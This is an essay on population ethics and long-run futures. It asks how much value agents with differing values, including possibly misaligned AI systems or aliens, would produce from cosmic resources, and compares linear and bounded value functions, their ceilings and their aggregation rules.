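# How Good or Bad Other Agents' Uses of Cosmic Resources Are, and What Compromise Can Recover

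## What is being judged, and on what scale

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy of all the galaxies that a civilisation could ever reach. Researchers who study the long-run future ask how much good will come of those resources when the agents who control them want different things. Suppose people with the correct values own one galaxy in every hundred and use it about as well as anyone could. Other agents, who may be ordinary people with ordinary wishes, AI systems whose goals nobody intended, or alien civilisations, own the remaining ninety-nine. The question is how much those ninety-nine galaxies are worth in the other agents' hands.

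The resources that other agents control might be worth nothing, a little, or nearly as much as they could be, or it might be better if they went unused. Since other agents own almost everything, how good the overall outcome is depends mainly on which of these is true. So does the amount that the two sides could gain from a deal, which is the practical reason for estimating how much those resources are worth.

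*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, so a 1% share is 200 million galaxies and the remaining 99% is 19.8 billion. The number is limited because the expansion of space is accelerating. *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2005) calculates that no signal or rocket leaving now can reach a galaxy whose light arrives here with a redshift above 1.69, although we can see many such galaxies. It estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, while *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, uses 10²². This fivefold difference matters little here, because what counts is the proportion each side holds.

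Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first waves of settlement to capture essentially everything that will ever be available, partly because a star system may be easier to defend than to seize. If they are right, early ownership of galaxies could last, and fixed shares are a reasonable first model of it.

### What "correct" means

Moral realists hold that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and that the correct values are the ones that match those facts. Antirealists deny that there are such facts, but they can also worry that the future will go against what they care about. MacAskill suggests that where realists speak of the correct moral view, antirealists can speak of the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

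The translation works for most purposes, but only realism implies that there is a single right answer to what the ninety-nine galaxies are worth, even if it is hard to find. On antirealism the answer depends on who is evaluating them, so two antirealists could assign the same galaxies different values, no matter how carefully they reflect, without either being mistaken.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) distinguishes a simple subjectivism, on which the better outcome is the one you now prefer, from a more sophisticated kind, on which it is the one an idealised version of you would prefer. Only the sophisticated kind allows someone to be wrong about their own values. Suppose someone feels today that only biological humans matter, and so assigns no value to a galaxy of happy digital minds (minds that run on computers). If they would change their mind on reflection, the sophisticated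 view counts that score as an error by their own standards. Such errors are easy to make because these galaxies will mostly contain things that nobody has yet had to think about.

### A scale built from gambles

Calling a future "half as good as the best" requires a scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill define one using gambles. They give the value 1 to a *best feasible future*, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and the value 0 to extinction, meaning that humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor. A future has value *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, so a future with value 0.5 is as good as a coin flip between the two. They call any future with a value above 0.5 a *mostly-great future*.

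Futures worse than extinction get negative values in the same way. We look for a gamble between the bad future and the best one that is exactly as good as extinction. If that gamble has a 1-in-11 chance of the best future and a 10-in-11 chance of the bad one, the bad future has value −0.1, because 1/11 × 1 + 10/11 × (−0.1) = 0.

This procedure needs a moral view whose rankings satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

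- *Completeness:* of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity:* if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity:* if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence:* mixing the same third prospect into two options, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

Some moral views fail one of these, such as the view that certain futures cannot be compared. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave such views aside, though they do not call them unreasonable.

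The gamble definition has a consequence that many people will find hard to accept. If a future seems wonderful but scores below 0.5, then a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than getting that wonderful future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitive, and add that "better" here concerns what to hope for. Someone can agree that the gamble has the higher value and still think it very wrong to take that risk with other people's lives.

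An evaluator who wants to value a future at 0.1 should therefore disregard how impressive it sounds and ask whether a 15 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better. If preferring that gamble seems absurd, either 0.1 is too low or the intuition needs revising.

### Share and value-efficiency

The rest of the discussion needs two quantities. The first is the *share*, *s*, which is the fraction of resources, not of people, that holders of the correct values control before any trade. It counts only resources whose owners would actually use them for good ends. In the opening example, *s* is 0.01.

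*Value-efficiency*, *v*, is the value that a use of resources yields per unit. The best use scores 1, leaving the resources unused scores 0, and harmful uses score below 0. If value simply adds up across galaxies (an assumption that bounded views reject), then the value of the whole before any trade is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *v*.

With *s* at 0.01, the total moves with *v* as follows.

| Others' value-efficiency (*v*) | What the ninety-nine galaxies add | Value of the whole |
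|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0199 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −0.01 | −0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| −0.1 | −0.099 | −0.089 |

When *v* is about 0.01, the others' enormous holdings contribute roughly as much value as the single well-used galaxy, doubling the total value of the universe. When *v* is about −0.01, they cancel the galaxy's value and bring the total to roughly zero. These values of *v* differ by only two percentage points, and nobody can estimate *v* that precisely.

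The two scales don't quite match at the top. A best feasible future is the best that could realistically happen, and it might not put every galaxy to its best use. If it put only half of them to that use and wasted the rest, a universe of perfect use would score 2 on the scale for futures. In what follows, a best feasible future means one that uses nearly all resources nearly as well as possible, so that the two scales agree.

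Each possible answer for *v* changes what a bargain is for.

- **Near zero.** Almost all the value that the others' galaxies could hold is missing, so nearly every galaxy that moves to a better use is a clear gain. Hope for a good outcome then rests on trade, or on the holders of the correct values having a large share to begin with.
- **Positive.** The others already produce some of what matters, and the higher *v* is, the less a bargain can add. Holders of the correct values should also be careful about what they ask for, since a deal that displaces a fairly good use has a cost.
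- **Negative.** Persuading the others merely to leave their galaxies empty would be an improvement. But an agent who can cheaply make things worse can also demand payment for not doing so, and Forethought treats such threats as a serious danger to the whole idea of compromise.

### Small is not the same as worthless

Valuing a use of a galaxy at 0 is very different from valuing it at 0.00001 of the best use, though the two numbers look alike in most tables. A value of 0 means that nothing in the galaxy matters and an empty one would have been just as good, whereas a galaxy valued at 0.00001 could be full of people who love their lives.

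In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader suggested that if future people will be very unlike us, we should expect the future to be "neutral". Moorhouse (2026) replied by warning of a "missing mood" in his own framing. Scoring futures as fractions of the best wrongly makes a low-scoring one sound barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, but its joy, freedom and discovery would still be entirely real, and they could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

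Moorhouse and MacAskill's *common-sense utopia* has a hundred billion free and happy people at any time, living with little suffering in or near our solar system. If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation around one star out of 10²² can hardly score above 10⁻²², even if it uses that star perfectly. The low score reflects the number of stars in the denominator and doesn't mean that the people's lives are any worse.

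How much the distinction matters in practice depends on the alternative. If the alternative is nothing, it matters a great deal, because a good person would work hard to save a common-sense utopia from destruction but would do nothing to save a galaxy of rubble. If the alternative is a real chance of the best feasible future, it hardly matters. With *v* at 0.00001, the ninety-nine galaxies add about a thousandth of what the one well-used galaxy adds, so a negotiator could round them to zero without harm. The same rounding would be a mistake if the alternative were nothing.

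The literature is not always clear about which claim is at issue. In a footnote in *Better Futures*, MacAskill writes that the vast majority of possible uses of resources are of "essentially zero value". That is plausible for *possible* uses, since nobody would want most arrangements of a galaxy's matter, but it is much less informative about the uses that owners with desires and plans would choose.

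### Compared with what?

The choice of zero matters as much as the choice of 1, because the same use of a galaxy can count as a gain or a loss depending on what it is compared with. Suppose the others would use a certain galaxy at *v* = 0.02. Their owning it is a gain of 0.02 if the galaxy would otherwise stay empty, a loss of 0.03 if a rival would otherwise use it at 0.05, and a gain of 0.12 if a rival would otherwise fill it with misery at −0.1.

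Extinction is a different baseline from empty space unless nobody else would settle the galaxies that humanity left behind. If extinction is scored at 0 and aliens would eventually settle those galaxies, a human future scores above 0 only if it is better than a future full of alien civilisations. Moorhouse and MacAskill briefly acknowledge this when they write that an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, *assuming* that the other galaxies would not otherwise go to extremely good ends.

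Choosing a zero point can bring in two further assumptions. One is that misaligned AI takeover belongs near zero. MacAskill's introduction to the series groups it with human extinction as "roughly zero-value" futures. That may be right, but an evaluator who builds it into the scale has already assumed what an AI system's galaxies are worth. The other is that empty space is neutral, which not everyone accepts. On some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, it might be best to keep most of the cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. People with those views will give almost any settlement a negative *v* on a scale that puts unused resources at 0.

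The safest approach is to score every use against empty space first, then subtract the alternative user's score separately. The choice of zero point affects the ratios between scores but not the differences, which is why 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10. "Ten times better than what the AI would do" is therefore meaningless until the speaker specifies the zero point.

### Where the question came from

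In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the "astronomical waste" of leaving the resources of space unused. He began with the loss from delay, since every year without settlement forgoes an immense number of lives that could have been worth living. According to *Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, later writers typically use the phrase to mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion instead. The relevant case here is flawed expansion, because assessing it requires judging what the settlers do once they arrive.

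In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that any future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth". Each of his examples removes one piece of human values. A mind without our dislike of repetition might replay a single perfected experience until the end of time. A mind that wanted to feel it was making discoveries, whether or not it was, would spend the future deceiving itself. A mind that did not value experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky anticipated the cosmopolitan reply that strange beings could find value in their own strange goals. He said he would welcome a civilisation vastly unlike ours, but that the wish for a varied and conscious universe is itself a human value, and an agent that only wants paperclips will not act on it.

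Yudkowsky claimed that such a future would be worthless, not merely that it would have a small fraction of the best future's value. He described it as something "whose loss you wouldn't mourn". His examples support this claim best for an agent that optimises everything around a goal with a vital part missing, and less well for agents who hold most human values but pursue them half-heartedly. In the comments on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson said he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this conclusion. Another commenter thought the problem went further than Yudkowsky allowed, because human moralities also differ from one another. A future that preserved human morals could therefore still horrify some humans, though it would be better than a galaxy of paperclips.

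That worry about other humans is close to the subject of the *Better Futures* essays, which Forethought published in August 2025. Their opening example shows why the size of the shortfall matters. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and its future, if it survives, will be worth 10 per cent of the best possible one. Raising that 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent would then do as much good as removing all risk of extinction, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.1.

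Whether the shortfall is so large depends on one's moral view. The essays call a view *easygoing* if it implies that many likely futures come close to the best feasible one, and *fussy* if it implies that only a narrow range does. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this more exact by imagining that humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes, whatever those are. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures would then be very unlikely, with a probability below 1 per cent, say. In one of their illustrations, a common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on a view that caps value and 0.0001 on a view that does not.

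## Easygoing and fussy views: how the shape of the value function decides

Two people can agree on every fact about a common-sense utopia and still score it at 0.8 and at 0.0001, because they disagree about how fast value grows as good things accumulate. A *value function* describes that growth by scoring each possible future based on what it contains. Its shape determines a good deal about the value of the ninety-nine galaxies, even before we know what their owners will do with them.

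### The test

The 1 per cent test for fussiness assumes that nobody tries harder than people do today to promote the best outcomes *de dicto*, which means pursuing them because they are good, whatever they turn out to be. A doctor who loves her patients makes the world better, but her work counts as this kind of effort only if she also asks what would be best and acts on the answer. The more likely mostly-great futures are without extra effort of this kind, the more easygoing the view.

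Leaving out deliberate effort separates the size of the target from whether anyone will hit it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the target to flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Someone with a fussy view can therefore still be optimistic if they expect people to aim well.

The cut-offs are conventions, and readers have questioned both ends of the scale. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum discussion of the essay, one reader wondered whether anything important happens in the best 0.01 per cent of futures. If most of the possible value lay there, the best feasible future would be far below the true maximum, and a view might count as easygoing only because the top of the scale was set so low. Another reader pointed out that "extinction" could mean a violent end next year or a gentle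 one after a million pleasant years. MacAskill agreed that the zero point should have been near-term extinction.

### Linear views

On a linear view, the value of a future is the sum of what each parcel of resources contributes, and no parcel's contribution depends on what happens elsewhere. If holders of the correct values own one galaxy in a hundred, and the other owners achieve a fraction *v* of the best possible value with theirs, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × *v*. This passes 0.5 only if *v* is above about 0.495, so the other owners would have to achieve nearly half of the best possible value without aiming for it. Linear views are therefore fussy unless ordinary uses come close to the best ones, and ordinary uses may be far worse.

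Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside two other unbounded value functions. If value grew faster than resources, settling space slightly sooner could be worth a high risk of extinction. If value grew more slowly than resources but without limit, the view would have most of the problems of bounded views and would still favour tiny chances of enormous gains.

They also consider a practical reason why a linear view might behave like a curved one. A utilitarian might care most about raising the chance of creating infinite value, or about striking deals with distant civilisations. She would try the most promising routes first, so each further galaxy would achieve less. They think her view would still be fussy, because few futures would be organised around such unusual goals.

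The main reason to give up linearity is that it favours extreme gambles. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the utopia is worth at most about 10⁻²² as much as a near-best future and the gamble about 10⁻⁵ as much, so the gamble is better by a factor of roughly 10¹⁷. Many people find this absurd, even as a claim about what to hope for, and the obvious way to avoid it is to put a ceiling on value.

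### A ceiling on the whole universe

The most natural bounded view puts the ceiling on everything that exists. Write *B* for the value of everything outside humanity's control and *x* for what humanity adds. If *f* is a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens towards a ceiling, humanity's contribution is

*f*(*B* + *x*) − *f*(*B*).

The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and it may hold a vast number of alien civilisations, so *B* may be far larger than *x*. If it is, humanity moves the universe along only a very short stretch of the value function, and a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight.

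Suppose the rest of the universe has value 1,000,000 and humanity can add at most 1. Let *f*(*y*) = *y* / (*y* + 1,000,000), where *y* is the total, so that *f* has a ceiling of 1. If humanity adds half of what it could, it achieves 50.00001 per cent of the possible gain in *f*, compared with exactly 50 per cent on a linear view. The ceiling makes almost no difference to how humanity's contribution is valued, so this view is practically as fussy as a linear one.

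Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a more general result of this kind. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better, and an additive one sums the value of each individual's life or experience. They show that when the background population, which our choices do not affect, is large enough, a wide range of non-additive axiologies have the same implications as some additive one. In the published version, they argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

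The argument has two weak points. First, it needs a large background. If humanity is alone, *B* is zero and the universe's ceiling is a ceiling on humanity. Second, it depends on the choice of curve. A stretch of the curve is nearly straight only if it is short compared with the distance over which the slope changes, not just short compared with the universe. Suppose the curve is *f*(*y*) = 1 − 2^(−*y*), with *y* measured in star systems' worth of value. Humanity's contribution is then 2^(−*B*) × (1 − 2^(−*x*)). The background contributes only a constant factor, which disappears when the scale is reset to run from 0 to 1, so one good star system still achieves half of what humanity can, however many aliens there are.

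So a view that caps the value of the whole universe can be easygoing, but this curve has a severe drawback. It flattens above zero but falls ever more steeply below it, so a net ten star systems' worth of bads scores 1 − 2¹⁰, or −1,023. Almost any risk of a slightly bad future would therefore outweigh a near-certainty of the best one.

### A ceiling on what humanity adds

Alternatively, the ceiling can apply only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor, whose value depends on what happens inside it and not on how many other bubbles there are. If the ceiling is very high, the curve is nearly straight over everything humanity could do, so the view is again linear in practice. If the ceiling is low enough that a common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to it, whether the view is easygoing or fussy depends on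 how it combines good things with bad ones.

Let *g* be the quantity of goods and *b* the quantity of bads, in units such that one of each would cancel out on a linear view. The curve *f* flattens towards a ceiling above zero, and *f*(0) = 0. The two ways of combining them are

- *joint aggregation:* *f*(*g* − *b*), which subtracts the bads and then applies the ceiling;
- *separate aggregation:* *f*(*g*) + *f*(−*b*), which applies the curve to goods and to bads and then adds the results.

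Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 goods and 1 bad to one with 5 goods and no bads. As an illustration, let *f*(*x*) = *x* / (1 + *x*) for goods and *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*) for bads, so that *f*(−1) = −0.5.

| | 10 goods, 1 bad | 5 goods, no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | *f*(9) = 0.90 | *f*(5) = 0.83 |
| Separate | *f*(10) + *f*(−1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | *f*(5) = 0.83 |

Joint aggregation ranks the mixed future above the pure one. Separate aggregation reverses that ranking because the last five goods add little once the curve for goods has flattened, while the single bad falls on the steepest part of the curve for bads.

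The reversal depends on the curve. With the gentler curve *x* / (20 + *x*), separate aggregation gives the mixed future 0.29 and the pure one 0.20, so both methods rank the mixed one higher. But for every curve of this mirror-image kind, separate aggregation gives a mixed but net-good future a lower score than joint aggregation does, because *f*(*g*) is always less than *f*(*g* − *b*) + *f*(*b*) when the curve is flattening.

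At cosmic scale the gap is dramatic. Imagine a civilisation spread across all 10²² reachable stars that puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use, which amounts to a single star system's worth. A common-sense utopia also occupies about one star system, and by assumption it gets at least halfway to the ceiling. If bads count symmetrically, one star system's worth of bads costs at least half the ceiling:

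- under separate aggregation, the total is below 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the future is not mostly-great;
- under joint aggregation, the total is *f*(10²² − 2), which is almost exactly 1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put the world's present wealth at $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is about four millionths of a cent. (They give less than a ten-millionth of a cent, but they seem to have confused cents with dollars.) If bads count for more than goods, or have no ceiling, an even smaller fraction is enough.

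A mostly-great future needs half the value of the best *feasible* future, not half the ceiling. Perhaps even the luckiest civilisation would fail to prevent one star system's worth of bads. On the curve above, the best feasible future would then score 0.5, and a future with almost three star systems' worth of bads would still count as mostly-great. This requirement is looser but still very strict, since it tolerates bads from fewer than three stars in 10²².

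The whole classification looks like this.

| View | Value of humanity's future, before rescaling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *g* − *b* | Fussy: most resources must go to nearly the best use |
| Ceiling on the universe | *f*(*B* + *g* − *b*) − *f*(*B*) | Fussy for most curves if *B* is large |
| High ceiling on humanity's contribution | *f*(*g* − *b*) or *f*(*g*) + *f*(−*b*), nearly straight | Fussy, like the linear view |
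| Low ceiling, separate aggregation | *f*(*g*) + *f*(−*b*) | Fussy: almost no bads allowed |
| Low ceiling, joint aggregation | *f*(*g* − *b*) | Easygoing |

### Is separate aggregation more natural?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think goods and bads should be added up separately, and much of their case against easygoing views depends on this. A reader in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* found it quite implausible, partly because it is unclear what unit should be counted as good or bad. If the unit is a moment, every toothache in a happy life adds to the bads. If it is a whole life, the good in that life outweighs the toothache, and only lives that are bad overall add to the bads. Linear views don't face this problem because the total is the same whichever unit is used.

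Separate aggregation also has a strange implication about copying. On the curve used above, a common-sense utopia in which one part in a million is bad scores 0.5 minus a millionth. If 10²² copies of it fill the reachable universe, the goods get very close to their ceiling, but the 10¹⁶ units of bads get very close to theirs too, and the total falls to about 10⁻¹⁶. Adding societies that their members love, and that would each have been splendid alone, therefore reduces the value of the world to almost nothing. Anyone who rejects joint aggregation because of its odd implications has a similar reason to doubt separate aggregation.

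### Objections to the easygoing branch

**Scale tipping.** Suppose *N* goods balance one bad, and a future contains a million galaxies of bads, *N* million galaxies of goods, and one common-sense utopia around a single star. The galaxies cancel out, so under joint aggregation the future is worth *f*(1) and counts as mostly-great. Without the utopia, it would be worth the same as extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change could matter so much.

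Such an exact balance is extremely improbable, but the same steepness also makes the future's value hard to estimate. If one galaxy in a hundred is well used and the rest are at *v* = −0.0100, the net good equals that of about 10¹⁸ well-used stars, and the future is almost perfect. At *v* = −0.0102, the net is about 10¹⁸ stars' worth of bads, and the future is far worse than extinction unless the disvalue of bads also has a low limit. On this view, an evaluator can ignore how good the other owners' galaxies are, so long as the total is positive, but must know exactly how bad they are if they are bad at all.

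In the forum discussion, one reader proposed avoiding scale tipping by multiplying the average welfare of individuals by a flattening function of their number. An extra happy star system then barely changes the value of a balanced universe, because it barely changes the average or the function of the number. With 10¹⁸ star systems split evenly between happiness and equally strong misery, one more happy system raises the average from zero to about 10⁻¹⁸ of the happy level. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had originally proposed such a view and that it avoids scale tipping, but he doubted that it otherwise differed much from joint aggregation.

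Under joint aggregation, enough moderately good lives can reach the ceiling, but on the averaging view quantity cannot make up for quality. If the best possible lives are a thousand times better than those in a common-sense utopia, the utopia can score no more than about a thousandth of the best on the averaging view. Averaging therefore removes scale tipping but can bring back fussiness, because the quality of lives limits the score.

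One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. A ceiling on humanity's contribution can imply that the dominant option is worse, even though it seems that it must be better. For example, suppose a distant region is equally likely to be empty or to hold a civilisation worth 10, and humanity has two plans.

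| | If the region is empty | If the region is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | adds 10, universe worth 10 | adds 10, universe worth 20 |
| Variable plan | adds 20, universe worth 20 | adds 1, universe worth 11 |

Each plan gives an even chance of a universe worth 20. Otherwise, the universe is worth 11 under the variable plan and 10 under the steady plan, so the variable plan dominates. But if we apply *f*(*x*) = *x* / (1 + *x*) to the value humanity adds, the steady plan scores 0.91 and the variable plan averages 0.73.

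The example is artificial, since real plans rarely do more good exactly when distant aliens are absent. But the objection is still serious because it shows that the function doesn't measure how good the universe is. A defender could reply that it measures something else worth caring about, such as how well humanity has done with what it had. That is reasonable, but such a measure doesn't show how good the overall outcome will be when aliens or AI systems own most of the galaxies.

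A view can count most of the likely futures as mostly-great and still imply that extinction would be better. This can happen if the value of goods has a low limit and the disvalue of bads has none, because the worst futures are then much worse than the best are good. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, extinction scores 0, the best feasible future scores 1 and the worst scores −10,000. A 99.99 per cent chance of the best future and a 0.01 per cent chance of the worst is then worth 0.9999 − 1 = −0.0001, slightly worse than extinction.

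Adding a floor avoids this but creates a different problem. In a world already near the floor, more suffering hardly lowers the score, so joint aggregation would favour a 50–50 gamble between an arbitrarily large increase in suffering and just enough goods to compensate for the existing bads.

But this objection doesn't favour separate aggregation, because separate aggregation with a ceiling on goods and no floor under bads has the same implication. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that human extinction might not be better if aliens would settle the galaxies humanity left empty and would be more likely to create something terrible.

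The dominance objection is the strongest of the three, because the other two depend on judgements about strange cases. Linear views also do badly when judged by such cases, given what they imply about choosing between a guaranteed utopia and a 0.001 per cent chance of something better. It also matters little that only one row of the table is easygoing, because the number of rows depends on how one draws the table, and a view designed to match common intuitions may deserve more credence than its single row suggests.

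### A bounded view from one of the essay's authors

MacAskill has since worked with Christian Tarsney on a bounded view of his own. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) presents it as a plausible answer to Derek Parfit's search for a theory of population ethics without unacceptable conclusions. In his replies to critics, MacAskill explains that, on this view, the value of a life or experience depends partly on how many similar ones already exist. Near-duplicates add less and less value, and their combined value approaches a bound. Since there are a limited number of kinds of experience, Forethought concludes that total achievable value has a ceiling, which helps the view avoid fanatical gambles.

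This kind of ceiling doesn't necessarily make a view easygoing. A hundred billion happy humans would probably cover only a small part of the range of possible good experiences, so a common-sense utopia could still score very low. A galaxy that its owner filled with copies of one happy life would also have little value on this view.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes the method behind the proposal. It objects that MacAskill calibrates his map of experiences to the moral intuitions that he and his collaborators endorse, not to independent facts, and compares this to a style of thinking that the philosopher Karl Popper opposed. The same objection applies to the case against joint aggregation wherever that case relies on a verdict seeming strange. But this objection doesn't provide another way to choose between value functions, and an evaluator who distrusts all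 such intuitions also loses the main reason for wanting a ceiling.

### Easygoing liberalism

Many people who think a common-sense utopia would be nearly ideal have no value function in mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this position *easygoing liberalism*. It holds that what matters is that people get to live the lives they want, and that abundance and freedom are basically enough for that.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a society could satisfy everyone in it and still have a flaw that ruins most of its value. Its citizens might own digital minds as property. The society might fill space with blissful beings who have no autonomy or knowledge, which would be a disaster if those things matter. Or it might refuse to create such beings, which would be a great waste if only bliss matters. They also distrust the sense that utopia is close, because people tend to think that one more improvement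 would make life nearly perfect, and then raise their standards once they have it.

One way to model the fragility of value is to treat a future's value as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, although the average factor is 0.5. If the same distribution also sets the value of the best feasible future, mostly-great futures have a probability of about 1.5 per cent with four factors and 0.6 per cent with five. Adding the fifth factor therefore takes the view below the 1 per cent threshold for fussiness.

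Critics have attacked this model from several directions:

- *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to keep every factor above zero, because humanity could easily produce futures of negative value, for instance by spreading suffering wildlife or mistreating digital minds. This is right about the model, but it doesn't help easygoing views, since adding terrible futures makes great ones no more likely.
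- A reader in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* argued that if value is so fragile, fixing one factor leaves many others wrong, and moving from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best achieves little. MacAskill accepted this for a hundred factors but not necessarily for five.
- In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader who accepted that the target is narrow asked why anyone should aim for it, when steady improvement from where we are is more likely to succeed.

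The last two concern what to do about fragility and leave the claim that value is fragile standing.

The best defence of easygoing liberalism comes from Moorhouse, who listed in the same thread some positions he thinks are "not totally doomed". One is held by someone who wants their own region to go well and the rest of the future to avoid anything morally repugnant. They expect other values to guide almost everything, and they don't mind. They need the ninety-nine galaxies only to be free of horrors. This is far easier to satisfy than a linear view, provided they can tolerate a few horrors somewhere among 10²² stars. If they can't, their view has the same extreme sensitivity as separate aggregation.

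Another defence is to reject one of the axioms behind the numerical scale. Someone might hold that a small utopia and a universe full of flourishing are incomparable, or that impartial goodness does not exist. Someone else might hold that no gamble involving extinction is as good as a guaranteed utopia, whatever the odds. This view rejects the continuity axiom and matches the ordinary reaction to such gambles exactly. But it also implies that a guaranteed utopia is better than a near-best future with a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction, which is harder to believe.

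Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that completeness is a very substantive assumption. They also cite work by Erik Carlson showing that some incomplete views still allow measurement on a ratio scale, so accepting incomparability does not guarantee that a view avoids the case against easygoing futures. Still, these views show that the case applies only to people who accept the gamble-based scale.

### Ceilings between low and high

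With a low ceiling on value, a single star system can achieve most of the possible value, while a high ceiling makes value almost linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill say little about the range between, except that a ceiling high enough to allow for many bads would no longer fit the intuition that a common-sense utopia is nearly ideal. That weakens the case for such a ceiling, but it doesn't make the view fussy.

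Let *x* be the total value on a linear view, where perfect use of everything scores 1. Let the curve be *x* / (0.1 + *x*), rescaled so that perfect use still scores 1. Suppose agents with the correct values own one galaxy in a hundred, and nobody produces any bads.

| Others' value-efficiency (*v*) | Linear total | Total with the intermediate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.57 |
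| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

On the intermediate view, a universe whose other owners are only a tenth as efficient as they could be is mostly-great, whereas on a linear view it is poor. A universe with 8 per cent of its resources turned to bads and the rest perfectly used would also be mostly-great on the intermediate view, even under separate aggregation. The view still limits humanity's contribution, so the dominance objection applies to it too. Whether it is easygoing depends on how often ordinary owners would reach a value-efficiency of about 0.1, and the shape of the curve doesn't determine that.

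## How far an ordinary use of resources falls below the best use

On a linear view, ninety-nine galaxies controlled by other agents are worth about as much as fifty put to the best use if that use is only twice as good as the average one, and about a tenth of one if it is a thousand times as good. Estimating *v* therefore requires estimating how value per unit of resources varies across the uses that owners are likely to choose, and how much better the best use is.

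How far an ordinary use falls below the best depends largely on whether the distribution of value has a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. The table compares a bell curve (mean 5, standard deviation 1) with two lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve. Its stand-in for the best use is one that only one in 10,000 uses beats.

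| Distribution of value per unit | Typical (median) use, as a fraction of the best | Average use, as a fraction of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Lognormal, standard deviation of the logarithm 1 | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| Lognormal, standard deviation of the logarithm 2 | 0.0006 | 0.004 |

In the last row the average is about seven times the median, because a few excellent uses pull it up. On a linear view the average is what counts, so anyone who judges *v* by imagining a typical galaxy will set it too low. Using the average works best when many owners choose independently, since the rare excellent uses will then appear at about their expected rate. If one owner or one fashion determines how every galaxy is used, the result will probably be closer to the typical value.

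### The case for a fat tail

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the distribution of value across possible uses of resources probably has a fat tail. If each parcel of resources contributes value separately, some arrangement of matter must yield the most value per unit, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. They suggest it could be anything from a planet with an epoch-long history to a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Owners could arrange the same matter in an astronomical number of other ways, so those who aren't looking for the best arrangement are unlikely to come close to it.

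They support this by comparison with wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the popularity of creative works, which all have fat tails. They think value for money also has fat tails, both among consumer goods and among global health programmes, for which they cite the philosopher Toby Ord.

The health comparison is the closest to the case of galaxies because it concerns good done per dollar. Wealth and cities grow partly because money earns more money and crowds attract newcomers, and no similar process obviously makes the contents of one galaxy better than another's. Even the health comparison is imperfect, because it shows that options vary enormously when nobody has sorted them by cost-effectiveness, whereas owners of galaxies will sort their options by what they want. How much closer this sorting brings them to the best use depends on how far their wants overlap with what is good.

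The argument from experience is more direct. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky that one might give ten years for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. If Russell had forty years left and meant four hours, his remark, taken literally, implies that an hour of ecstasy is worth about 90,000 hours of ordinary life. If Dostoevsky meant five seconds, his implies a ratio of about 60 million. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade and treat the remarks as a sign of how extreme the experiences felt.

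### Surveys of intense experience

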